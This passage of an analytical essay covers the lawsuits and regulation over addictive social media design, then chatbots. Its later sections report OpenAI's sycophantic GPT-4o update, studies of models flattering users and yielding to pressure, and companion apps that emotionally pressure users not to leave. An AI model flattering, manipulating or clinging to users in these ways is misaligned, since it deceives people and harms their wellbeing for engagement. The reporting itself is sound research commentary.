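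In the best-known exchange, a Meta researcher who studied users' experience called Instagram "a drug", according to The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026), which draws on court filings. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, reports that a colleague answered "Lol, I mean, all social media". It also reports that K.G.M.'s lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, about the exchange when Mosseri testified. The messages show that some employees were worried, or at least joked about it, but not how many users had a problem.

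According to Michigan Public, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that the company had no interest in harming people, because unhappy users would leave. In the two-selves model, however, users may keep using a feed that makes them worse off if they don't foresee their own loss of control, and children are less likely than adults to foresee it.

Lanier also asked about beauty filters. Experts hired by Meta had said that the filters contributed to girls' problems with body image, but Zuckerberg had thought it "paternalistic" to remove them. Meta kept the filters available without recommending them. For adults, that may be a reasonable compromise between what they want in the moment and the goals they hold on reflection. It is harder to defend for children, who have had less time to work out such goals.

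The companies argued that K.G.M.'s troubles had other causes. Her medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and Meta said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Google said that YouTube was more like television than social media, and that she had used it less as she got older. It also said she had watched YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, for an average of about one minute a day since the feed began in 2020.

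That last figure badly weakens the claim about Shorts, but she had started using YouTube many years before Shorts existed, and she also blamed autoplay. She didn't have to prove that either app was the main cause of her problems, only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in them. Instagram might make a girl from a troubled home much unhappier even if she would have been unhappy without it.

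After more than 40 hours of deliberation, ten of the 12 jurors sided with her; nine were needed. They found that both companies knew, or should have known, that their design was dangerous to minors, and had failed to warn of it. They awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million as punishment, because they found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Meta was to pay $4.2 million (70 per cent) and Google $1.8 million (30 per cent).

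Meta and Google asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and she refused on 9 June. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her as finding "substantial evidence" that Meta's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". Insurance Journal (2026) adds that Kuhl pointed to the repeated instructions to ignore content. A judge can refuse to overturn a verdict she disagrees with if she decides that a reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence.

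### Appeals, settlements and the federal cases

Meta filed its notice of appeal in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026), and Google followed within a week. The appeals will likely focus on Section 230 and the First Amendment, because Judge Kuhl ruled on both many times before the trial began. The companies will explain their arguments in later filings, according to the Associated Press' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict* (2026).

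The $6 million award is small for either company, but K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a test case chosen to help settle similar ones. About 2,000 other suits depended partly on its outcome. If each ended in the same award, the total would be $12 billion. Awards would probably vary, since the plaintiffs differ in how much they used the apps and what else was going on in their lives, but the possibility of a total on that scale gives a company reason to settle.

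Most of the later cases have ended in settlements. Two teenagers, aged 16 and 18, brought the second Los Angeles case to reach trial. They had begun using YouTube as early as age 3, and they too blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for habits they couldn't control. Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled with them before the trial, and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled in early November 2026, soon after jury selection began. Novak Jones (2026), in *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, reports that the first school district chosen for a trial has also settled with all the companies, and that the next test cases should begin in March 2027. At the end of 2026, K.G.M.'s was still the only Los Angeles case in which a jury had reached a verdict.

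The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but on different grounds. It found that Meta had misled consumers about how safe its apps were, in a case that centred on sexual predators.

Many other claims are before federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California. She also let design claims go forward. According to the legal news service MLex, she found evidence of "actionable defects" that caused compulsive use independently enough of content that Section 230 did not bar the claims. In August 2026, four states went to trial before her against Meta, arguing that it had told the public its apps were safe while its leaders knew otherwise. MLex (2026) describes the internal documents the states used, including some that earlier juries had not seen.

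Within ten days, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the settlement at up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed. The changes to the apps may matter more than the money. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school, hide the number of likes on minors' posts, and offer teenagers a feed that doesn't use their data to choose posts.

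Infinite scroll stays, and teenagers get the personalised feed unless they opt out. Most probably won't, because few people change any setting on a platform. The time limit should have more effect because it applies by default. But people in the *Digital Addiction* experiment set their own limits, whereas a 17-year-old who is given a two-hour limit may see it as an obstacle to get round, even if they would have picked two hours themselves.

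About $5 billion of the money depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. If they do, Meta's daily limit will also drop to one hour. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". Meta has an interest in its competitors facing the same restrictions, but its argument has some support. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, more than half of the time that adults saved through their limits went to other apps. Common rules would also help with the product market trap, in which students stay on an app because their friends are there. Teenagers who have to stop at midnight would miss less if everyone else had to stop then too.

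An independent auditor will check whether Meta keeps its promises, but Bansal and Hendrix quote an expert who expects the auditor's reports to remain confidential. If so, parents and outside researchers may never learn whether the limits reduced late-night use or moved it elsewhere.

### Whether "addiction" is the right word

The jury did not have to diagnose anyone with social media addiction, and doctors have no agreed diagnosis for it. The two manuals that psychiatrists mostly use, one American and one from the World Health Organization, include gambling disorder but not social media addiction. Under these manuals, people can therefore be addicted to an activity as well as a drug, but each activity needs its own evidence. When diagnosing addiction, clinicians generally check whether someone can't stop even though the behaviour is seriously damaging their life.

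Much heavy use looks more like a habit, an automatic response to a familiar cue, than an addiction. Someone who opens Instagram at every bus stop has a strong habit, but it may do no harm. Nautilus describes research in which 18 per cent of adult Instagram users agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only about 2 per cent had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Calling heavy use an addiction can also be harmful, because people prompted to think of their use that way felt less in control of it. If habit is the problem, turning off notifications may work better than treatment.

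The defendants said there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. K.G.M.'s experts described studies that link regular use with worsening depression, anxiety and body image. This link could arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Experiments avoid that problem, and those in which adults gave up a platform for a few weeks found only small improvements in well-being.

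But those experiments measured averages among adults, and K.G.M. was a child who said she was online all day. A product can leave most people about as happy as before and seriously harm a few. Even among the adults in the *Digital Addiction* experiment, the estimated amount of overuse varied widely. A small average effect therefore doesn't refute K.G.M.'s claim, but it is a reason not to assume that the same features harmed the other plaintiffs.

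Allcott, Gentzkow and Song use a narrower definition, which counts a feature as addictive if its users would turn it down in advance. This requires no diagnosis, so it covers the adult who loses 20 minutes of sleep a night and is otherwise fine. A company could test for it by asking people each evening whether they want autoplay the next day and counting how many switch it off, which would be a better test than anything the jury heard.

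*Another social media 'addiction' trial starts today. Its claims are weak* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, warns that lawyers could use the same arguments against religious groups and fast food. That would be a real danger if being hard to give up were enough for liability. The narrower definition helps because most people who attend church every week would also choose in advance to attend. This might be less true of people who regularly eat fast food.

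The definition is hard to apply to children because it depends on people knowing what they would want. A nine-year-old may say she wants unlimited videos tomorrow, but that does not show that they serve her considered goals, so someone else has to judge for her. K.G.M.'s mother testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the dangers. She learned about them from a television programme long after her daughter had started using the apps.

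### Rules on feeds, features and accounts

Lawsuits deal with harm after it has happened, and their outcome depends on one person's history. Several governments have tried to set rules for everyone.

| Rule | What it restricts | Whom it protects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, TikTok case | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, personalised ranking | All users | Preliminary finding, February 2026 |
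| EU Digital Fairness Act | Addictive design, among other practices | Consumers, especially minors | Planned |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Personalised feeds and night-time notifications without a parent's consent | Under 18 | Passed in 2024; applies 180 days after final rules |
| California's SB 976 | Personalised feeds without a parent's consent | Under 18 | Allowed to take effect during a court challenge |
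| Australia's minimum age | Holding an account | Under 16 | In force since 10 December 2025; challenged in court |

The European Commission has gone furthest on design. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026, the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had broken this law by failing to assess how its design could harm users, including vulnerable adults. It said that constant new videos put people on "autopilot", and that TikTok's screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender system.

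TikTok rejected the finding. After a preliminary finding, a company can see the evidence and reply. The Commission can then drop the case, accept promises from the company or fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Digital Fairness Act would add rules on addictive design to consumer law. Once the Commission proposes it, the European Parliament and the member states will have to agree on a text, which usually takes years.

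New York and California instead prohibit platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed" unless a parent agrees. Both laws define this roughly as a feed that uses data about the user to choose or rank posts. Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow. New York's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, has challenged California's law, SB 976, as a violation of free speech. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *August & September 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, report that a federal appeals court let the law take effect while that case continues.

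This definition is easy to apply, but it has little to do with whether people can stop. It covers a personalised feed of calculus tutorials but not an endless list of the latest posts from 900 accounts. If teenagers respond as adults did to latest-first feeds in 2020, the laws will reduce use somewhat but also expose them to more material from untrustworthy sources. Because the laws restrict ranking itself, they also raise the free-speech question that K.G.M.'s lawyers mostly avoided.

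Australia restricts children's accounts instead of regulating the feed. Platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube must take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts, or face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Reddit has challenged the law in the country's highest court. In January 2026, the online safety regulator reported that platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts.

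That is a large number for a country of about 27 million people, but it is a count of accounts rather than of children or hours of use. Some children had several accounts, some will have opened new ones with a false age, and others may have moved to apps the law doesn't cover. It would be better to compare how 15- and 16-year-olds spend their evenings before and after the change. Even if the law fully succeeded, the apps' design would stay the same, so a girl who joins Instagram at 16 would get the same feed with less practice at resisting it.

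Except for the EU's rules, all of these protect only minors. Restrictions are easier to justify for children, because their judgement is still developing and parents already make decisions for them. But adults also stay up watching later than they meant to, and every participant in the *Digital Addiction* experiment was an adult. According to Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*, if the verdicts stand, platforms will likely face pressure to scale back the features for children and possibly for adults too.

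A curfew for adults would be hard to defend, since many people who are up at midnight want to be. A government could instead require platforms to let users set limits in advance and change them only for the following day, as Phone Dashboard did. Users would still choose when to stop, but they could make that choice in the morning. Such limits would do little for people who don't know they have a problem. A default break late in the evening, which users could switch off the day before, might reach more of them.

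## Chatbots trained on user approval

A chatbot usually waits for its user to write something, so it has no autoplay or infinite scroll. Its developers can still train it to serve people's momentary wants by rewarding the answers they like at the time. OpenAI did this by accident in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users.

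### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with users or praised them without good reason. It also confirmed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

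In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its second, from 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The update also included changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

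Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on expected approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.8 on expected approval. If approval has a tenth of the total weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.62. If approval has four-tenths, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.64. Any new signal takes weight from the old ones, so this shift can happen without anyone deciding that honesty matters less.

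Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were referring to its tone and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI's written rules for the model discourage sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk, but the company had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

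The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the mistake because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new training signal. A model trained to get more thumbs-up will tend to do well in a test that counts them. OpenAI has since promised to block a release when testers have serious doubts about a model's behaviour, even if the figures look good.

All of this is OpenAI's own early assessment, which says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem. Neither account reports a test that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the ratings may have contributed less than people usually assume.

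### Why approval resembles a click

Suppose a man is angry with his sister and asks a chatbot to look over a message to her. The chatbot tells him he has every right to be angry and sharpens the wording. He gives the response a thumbs-up before he sends the message, so the rating that goes into the training data can't reflect how his sister reacts.

A user's rating of a chatbot's answer, like a click on a video, records only what the person felt at that moment. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies train on ratings anyway because they are plentiful and cheap, while finding out whether advice helped means following up with people for days or weeks.

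YouTube introduced star ratings to correct the faults of watch time, and viewers give them after watching a video. Ratings are a problem for chatbots because users usually rate advice before trying it. They therefore work much better for a request to shorten a paragraph, where the user can check the result immediately, than for a question about whether to leave a job.

### What flattery does to a quarrel

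The best evidence that users can approve of chatbot responses that do not benefit them is from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which first measured how often 11 language models side with the user. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models told them, on average, that they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. On a separate set of statements about possibly harmful acts, such as deceiving someone, the models endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time.

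Reddit users can misjudge who is in the wrong, and the researchers say that their verdicts probably reflect American norms. But a chatbot given only one side of a dispute has little basis for overruling people who read the same account and still decided that the writer was in the wrong.

The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute like those on the forum and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the other, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either readily took their side or did not. The table shows how the sycophantic group differed from the other. The first two rows are in points on a seven-point scale.

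| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Both groups that got sycophantic answers also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The effects barely changed when the researchers allowed for personality, age and attitudes to AI, so they don't seem confined to unusually gullible people. In its sycophantic answers, the chatbot mentioned the other person and their possible point of view less often, which may partly explain the effects. In the version published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 participants and reach the same conclusion.

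Training on user ratings would reinforce the answers that made people less willing to apologise. The word "dependence" in the paper's title is too strong, because the experiments measured only trust and a stated wish to return after a single session. They also measured people's willingness to repair a relationship, not whether they apologised. The experiments compared two chatbots, so some of the gap may come from the less agreeable one making people more willing to apologise than they would have been on their own.

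The experiment with real conflicts also doesn't show whether the flattered participants were wrong. The researchers asked for ambiguous, fairly minor disputes, and some people who felt less need to apologise may not have owed an apology. But they became surer of themselves without learning anything new about the other person, so they had little reason for the added confidence.

### Following advice without feeling better

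Flattery from chatbots matters more because people often follow their advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Of those who talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, 75 per cent later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the follow-up took place after two weeks, and the figure was still 60 per cent for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations.

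Luettgau and colleagues report that the advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with a casual conversation. This is not evidence of harm. One conversation is a small intervention, and two weeks is too short for a change of career to improve well-being. Advice from a friend might do no better in the same trial. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and some may have claimed to follow advice they had forgotten. The trial does show that people will act on advice that does them no measurable good, so the fact that they approve of advice or follow it is not a reliable sign that it works.

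However, in an experiment on moral advice described in *Tailored to you* (2026), participants seldom adopted an AI system's recommendation if the reasons it gave were bad. This tendency offers some protection against poor advice, but less when a fluent model can produce plausible reasons for whatever the user already wants to do.

### Choosing answers for now or for later

If people tend to approve of answers that serve what they want in the moment, they should choose different answers when they have a longer-term aim in mind. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs as Oracles*. They say that people use a chatbot as an oracle when they ask it to settle a personal question that has no agreed answer, such as "Does this text mean that she is upset?" Someone who instead asks for a few ways to read the text still makes the judgement themselves.

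The researchers trained four small open models to leave more of the judgement to the user. For each question in the training data, another model wrote an answer that offered information or encouraged reflection instead of a verdict, and the training shifted the models towards answers like these. The researchers then showed 198 people ten questions each, with one answer from an original model and one from its retrained version. They used only pairs in which the retrained model's answer left more to the user.

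One randomly chosen group was asked which answer they would prefer, and picked the retrained model's answer 46 per cent of the time. The other group was asked which they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves and develop their own interpretation, and picked the retrained model's answer 53 per cent of the time.

The difference between the groups is consistent with the concern, but it is small. Over ten questions, people in the second group chose the retrained model's answer 5.3 times on average, compared with 4.6 times in the first group. The second group's preference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). That calculation seems to treat all the choices as independent, even though each person made ten, so the uncertainty is probably larger. The participants were also judging answers to other people's questions and had nothing at stake.

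The second figure is surprisingly low at 53 per cent, since the instruction practically described the retrained models' answers. Perhaps the retraining made the answers worse in other ways, or perhaps a clear verdict can help people think. *LLMs as Oracles* mentions research on coin tosses that found people's feelings about the result reflected what they already preferred. Similarly, someone who feels disappointed on reading "You should take the job" might realise that they don't want it.

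Training can amplify even a small preference. If people choose verdicts 54 per cent of the time, a reward model that learns only this average will score verdicts higher, and training will push the chatbot towards them in every conversation. *LLMs as Oracles* found a sign of this by scoring its retrained models with an existing reward model. The models that left the most to users got the lowest scores, partly because they asked more clarifying questions.

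*LLMs as Oracles* cites a large analysis of real conversations with language models, which found that "disempowering" ones can get higher ratings from users. An example is a conversation in which the chatbot writes the full text of a personal message that depends on the sender's own values. The finding is consistent with the experiments on sycophancy, but a high rating doesn't show that the user lost anything. Someone who struggles to write a letter of condolence may still be glad a year later that a chatbot drafted it.

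*LLMs as Oracles* reanalyses a three-week experiment in which 1,015 Americans talked regularly to a chatbot that affirmed them, contradicted them or stayed balanced. People asked for verdicts in 5.4 per cent of their messages to the affirming chatbot, compared with 4.4 per cent for the balanced one, and the share rose over the three weeks. This looks like a mild form of dependence, but flattery can't fully explain it, because the figure for the contradicting chatbot was 5.5 per cent. A chatbot with firm opinions of any kind may lead people to ask for more of them.

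### When the user pushes for the easy option

In most of these studies, the user's long-term goal has to be guessed. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) presents a test that states the goal. Kelley and Riedl had GPT-4o write 250 scenarios about people whose immediate preference conflicts with something they want to achieve. In one, the person wants to avoid injury but prefers extreme workouts to gradual progress.

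One copy of a language model, Qwen3, then played an adviser instructed to help the person reach the goal. Another copy played the person and, for ten rounds, objected to anything that took effort. In each round, a separate model judged whether the adviser still supported the goal or had moved to the easy option.

The odds that the adviser had shifted its position rose by about 42 per cent with each round. At that rate, a 10 per cent chance would rise to nearly 50 per cent after six more rounds. Giving the adviser a short profile of the user, with details such as age, education and personality, made no difference. But when the simulated user argued from personal experience, family and feelings, the odds were more than four times as high as with ordinary objections.

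This is the same problem the midnight viewer has. Someone may tell an assistant on Sunday that they want to save money, then argue on Friday for an exception, and an assistant that yields to persistence will help them spend the money. People are also likely to use details of their own lives in their arguments, as the more successful simulated users did.

The test was artificial, though, because no real person took part and one model played both sides. The adviser was also told why an agreeable answer would be tempting, which may have made such answers more likely. Giving way isn't always a mistake either, because a person who will never follow a strict plan may get further with a lenient one. The judge was supposed to count only concessions that undermined the goal, but these are hard to identify, even for a human coach.

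Personal information had a better effect in a study by Kelley and Riedl, who gave nine models single questions from people seeking advice. When given a profile of the user, most models offered more emotional support and challenged the user's view of the problem more often. A chatbot can therefore be warmer without being more compliant, at least in its first answer.

### How far the comparison with feeds holds

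People can ask a chatbot to disagree with them. The man with the angry message could have written, "Tell me how my sister will read this." No feed offers an equally simple option. ChatGPT's users can also save instructions that apply to later conversations. A saved request for criticism is a little like a daily limit chosen in the morning, but it is a weak commitment device because the user can withdraw it in the next message.

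Such instructions do have an effect. In *LLMs as Oracles*, models gave fewer verdicts when told that the user wanted to figure things out for themselves. Prompting a model to work out the user's long-term goals before answering was not enough, so the user, or someone acting for them, has to state the goal.

That requires people to notice how they use a chatbot, and many don't. For the same paper, 52 regular users donated about 140,000 of their messages. Only 12 of them correctly named the kind of personal request they made most often. The most common kind was asking the chatbot to decide for them, which ranked fourth in their own estimates. After seeing an analysis of their messages, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said the amount was about right and 4 wanted to use it more.

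The analysis's wording may have influenced those answers, because it labelled requests for verdicts "Tell me what to think or do", and few people would be proud of asking for that. Still, the users resemble the naive people in the economists' models, who see no need for a limit.

Chatbots also differ from feeds in that many of their answers can be checked. A programmer soon finds out whether code runs, so chatbot developers needn't rely on user approval there. Requests for verdicts on personal questions made up about 13 per cent of the most recent donated messages, even though the researchers had picked people who used chatbots for personal matters. Checkable answers don't remove the problem entirely, however. When Kelley and Riedl tested models on law and philosophy questions, a user who insisted on a wrong answer could still get the model to agree.

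Users could also see the flattery in GPT-4o's replies after the update, whereas someone scrolling through a feed can't see which posts the ranking left out. OpenAI thanked the users who had complained. But participants in the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues rated sycophantic responses as higher quality, which suggests that milder sycophancy is easy to mistake for good advice.

Newer models may be less sycophantic, but the evidence is mixed. After the failed update, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), a pair of studies with 210 participants, experts rated GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. Even if GPT-5 did flatter people less, a company that tracks its models' ratings would notice the lower scores on the other measures.

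*LLMs as Oracles* measured a related tendency in models from 2026 and found that newer models were no better. GPT-5.5 gave verdicts more readily than any other model family tested. When asked to choose what a user wanted, the large commercial models picked a fast answer about half the time, and the small open ones did so at most 8 per cent of the time. A verdict need not flatter the user, since it can be "you should apologise". The models that sided with the user in 51 per cent of the Reddit disputes date from 2025 or earlier, and running the same posts through current models would show how often they still do so.

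## Companion chatbots and attachment

Companies offer *companion chatbots* as friends, partners or characters to form a relationship with. Replika gives each user one companion, while Character.AI and PolyBuzz let users choose from millions of characters. These companies are selling the chatbot's warmth, whereas OpenAI called it a mistake when ChatGPT began to flatter its users, and withdrew the update.

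Many people also turn to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for company. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of that third had used a general-purpose chatbot.

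Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, point out that all of these bring in more when people talk for longer and don't leave. Attachment encourages both. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, considered spending money they "did not really have" to see how a new companion would develop without restrictions. People who switch companions also lose a shared history. Another user in the study could have rebuilt a character on a rival service, but said it wouldn't feel like the same companion.

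Paying to keep a relationship with a companion chatbot isn't in itself a sign of harm, since people also pay for a gym because their friends go there. The chatbot becomes a problem if it keeps people talking when they had decided to do something else.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

People often tell a chatbot that they are leaving, which gives the software a plain statement that they have decided to stop. A feed rarely has this information, because people leave it by closing it. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations in three sets of chatbot records, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

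Researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six popular companion apps. After four exchanges they sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and classified the app's reply. On five of the apps, an average of 37 per cent of replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The share was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 27 on Character.AI and 14 on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies pressured the user to stay.

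No real users took part in this audit, and the companions might respond differently to someone who had used them for months. De Freitas and colleagues also don't know what caused the replies. A company could have asked for them, training could have rewarded them, or a model could have been playing a clingy character. A companion can work without such replies, as Flourish does, but that doesn't prove that the other apps use them for profit.

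The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral reply or one of five taken from the audit. People could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the five replies or a slightly different neutral one, and rated how likely they were to stop using the app.

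| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm, in words | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

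The hint kept people six times as long as the neutral reply and made them no more inclined to quit, so a company that tested all six replies would have good reason to choose it. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity to 68 points out of 100, compared with 52 without it, but people who saw it didn't expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more than others did. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

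Some of the other replies kept people talking by annoying them. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the user said again that they wanted to leave. Many users were polite. One person, whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm, offered to come back later: "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

Because the replies were assigned at random, they caused the extra time. But the participants said goodbye because the experiment required it, not because they had decided to leave, and they may have had nothing better to do. It is also unclear whether people would stay an extra minute and a half every evening or learn to ignore the hint.

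For some users, the pressure lasts longer than one session. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) felt obliged to look after their companions' feelings, and one woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. These accounts describe how the pressure feels but don't establish how many users experience it.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, long enough to look for dependence. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

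The trial's best-known finding is that people who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. A person having a bad month may feel lonelier and also want to talk more. Daily use averaged five minutes, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion chatbot.

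Over the four weeks, participants as a group became slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

In the randomised comparisons, people who used the expressive voice were less dependent than people who typed, for the same amount of daily use. People given personal topics were less dependent than those who chose their own, though slightly lonelier. These results don't suggest that a more human-like chatbot always creates more dependence.

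However, the expressive voice led people to talk for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. If longer use causes dependence, comparing people with equal use leaves out the harm the voice does by increasing use. Dependence was low in any case, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk and colleagues varied how much the chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. They used a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activity while it writes. Adding this vector made the model joke, claim to have feelings and show an interest in the user, and subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers controlled the direction and strength of this effect by multiplying the vector by a number between −1 and +1.

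They randomly assigned the 2,028 adults from their survey to one of five doses. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about emotional and personal matters and others about politics.

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between *liking* an experience, which is the pleasure it gives, and *wanting* it, which is the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a person can want something without liking it, as when a smoker craves cigarettes that no longer taste good.

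After the first conversation in the trial, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the relationship-seeking models and partly because they warmed to the distant ones. They never found the relationship-seeking models more helpful.

People with relationship-seeking models kept wanting them, even as they felt less and less understood by them. They felt sadder when each week's conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, again by about 6 points. After four weeks, the researchers found no difference between the relationship-seeking and distant models in people's emotional health or in their loneliness and social contact.

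Of all the evidence on chatbots so far, this pattern comes closest to showing an impulse served to the user's detriment. If someone wants the next conversation more while enjoying it less, pleasure is a weaker defence of the habit than it is for someone who watches videos at midnight. A sceptic can argue that the viewer's enjoyment counts for as much as the lost sleep. If the conversations don't improve the chatbot user's health either, neither pleasure now nor a benefit later explains why they want to return, and they still lose time they could have spent on something else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan would count such a conversation as something a user consumes but doesn't want on reflection.

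But the pattern is weaker than it first sounds. Ratings of the friendly models fell by only about 3 points over the month, and people still found them more engaging than the distant ones at the end. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad to lose something without being hooked on it. The researchers also set the schedule, so they measured whether people said they wanted more, not whether they came back on their own. When the study ended, 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, but the friendly models got no more goodbyes on average than the distant ones.

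Kirk and colleagues also report that 23 per cent of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. Wanting rose for 68 per cent of people and liking fell for 41 per cent, so about 28 per cent would show both by chance if the two were unrelated. The comparison between the randomised groups is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a friendly model instead of a distant one, and for every 11 who also discussed emotional matters instead of politics.

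Enjoyment and attachment both peaked when the model was at about half strength, and at full strength it put people off. A company that adjusted its chatbot until users liked it best would therefore also arrive at the version they found hardest to give up, and it couldn't tell this from the ratings. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already at 0.28 on their scale.

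### Relief now and loneliness later

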